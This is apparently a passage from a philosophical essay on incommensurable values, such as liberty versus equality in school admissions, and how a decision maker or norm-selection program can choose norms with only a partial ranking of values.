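The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. Suppose a city can let parents choose their children's school, which serves liberty, or assign places by lottery, which serves equality. A councillor thinks neither rule is better. If they were equally good, any improvement to one would make it better than the other, so a lottery with slightly shorter bus rides would be better than parental choice. She doesn't think it would be. In her view, then, the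 original rules are not equally good either, and none of the ordinary comparisons (better, worse or equally good) applies to them.

The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this the small improvement argument. Joseph Raz's example is a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. No scoring method can represent the councillor's view, because if both rules score 1.2 and the shorter rides add 0.01, the improved lottery scores higher.

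Philosophers explain cases like this in several ways:

| Explanation | What it means for the councillor |
| --- | --- |
| She doesn't know enough | One rule may well be better, and she should keep trying to find out |
| "Better" is vague, as "bald" is (John Broome) | It is indeterminate which rule is better, so she can defend a range of weights |
| The rules are only roughly equal (Derek Parfit) | The comparison is imprecise even for someone who knows all the facts |
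| The rules are on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal (Chang) | She may choose either and commit herself to it |
| The rules are not comparable (Raz) | She has reasons for each, so she may choose either |

The appeal to vagueness has the advantage of simplicity, since everyone already accepts that words can be vague. But Broome's main argument for it relies on a principle that other philosophers have attacked with many counterexamples.

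Chang argues for parity by comparing Mozart with Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and their fields are so different that calling them equal seems wrong. She imagines a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, until the last is clearly less creative than Mozart. That last sculptor is comparable with Mozart, and a slight drop in creativity shouldn't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so she concludes that Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. In her chapter of the 2022 collection *Value Incommensurability*, she adds that people can resolve vagueness by an arbitrary decision, such as a coin toss, but that deciding a hard choice this way leaves something unresolved.

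A decision maker doesn't have to settle this dispute, because every explanation except ignorance implies that exact weights are more precise than the values themselves. Liberty and equality can still be compared in some cases. A rule that greatly increased liberty and only slightly reduced equality could be clearly better than the alternative. But a table of weights sets a fixed rate of exchange between the two values, and no such rate holds in every case.

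The qualitative method has the same problem, even though it uses no such table. James Griffin says that one value trumps another if any amount of the first is worth more than any amount of the second. The qualitative method gives a higher-ranked value this absolute priority, which is one of the strongest possible comparisons between values.

### Choosing norms without a complete ranking

A decision maker with only a partial order of values can test every weighting she finds defensible, instead of filling the gaps with random numbers as the 2018 method did. She then discards any norm set that another one beats. One set beats another only if it scores at least as high under all of those weightings and higher under at least one.

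In the litter example, suppose she can say only that civility matters between half as much and twice as much as timeliness. She can rule out the duty to clean up all litter, because the duty to clean up litter in one's way always scores higher. She can't rule out that second duty, the permission to kick litter aside, or having no norm at all, because each scores highest at some ratio in the range. If she can say that civility matters between two and four times as much as timeliness, the duty to clean up litter in one's way scores highest at every ratio in the range, so she doesn't need an exact figure.

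Finding the range is hard because researchers often collect data in a way that hides incommensurability. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that they generally make people state a preference between two options and don't let them answer that the options are incomparable. People's choices can also hide incommensurability. As *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) explains, someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked arbitrarily, or may have talked herself into a preference. A program that learns weights from choices can't distinguish these cases.

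Letting people answer "incommensurable" helps only if they can distinguish incommensurability from uncertainty and indifference. A researcher could improve one option slightly and ask again. Someone who was indifferent should now prefer the improved option. Someone who still hesitates may find the options incommensurable or may just be unsure.

When several norm sets survive, theories of rational choice differ on whether the decision maker can justify picking one. A strict theory requires the chosen option to be at least as good as every other, and there may be no such option among the survivors. Amartya Sen's more permissive theory requires only that no other option be better, so the decision maker can justify picking any survivor.

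*The Specification Trap* argues that an AI system in this position has to use a hidden weighting, break the tie arbitrarily, or ask people each time, which doesn't scale. Asking people is much more practical for a legislature, which passes few enough laws to vote on the hard cases. Herlitz, in *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting*, also argues that incommensurability can help combine substantive criteria with a fair procedure. This suggests that a society could use its values to narrow the choice of norms, then vote on the options that remain. The vote would settle which school rule the city adopts, but some of the conflict may remain. *Tragic Incommensurability and Legal Judgment* argues that consensus procedures cannot wholly neutralise such conflicts in the law.

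Freedom to choose any survivor can also leave the city worse off over time, a risk the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on incommensurability describes for careers. The city might adopt parental choice, switch later to a lottery slightly worse than the one it rejected, and then switch to a slightly worse form of parental choice. It could defend each switch because the two rules were incommensurable, but it would end up with a worse version of the rule it started with. Broome answers that choosing one option over another also means choosing it over anything worse than the rejected option, so the city should keep parental choice unless it repudiates its first decision. A norm selection program could follow this advice by recording the norm sets the city has rejected and excluding any set worse than one of them.
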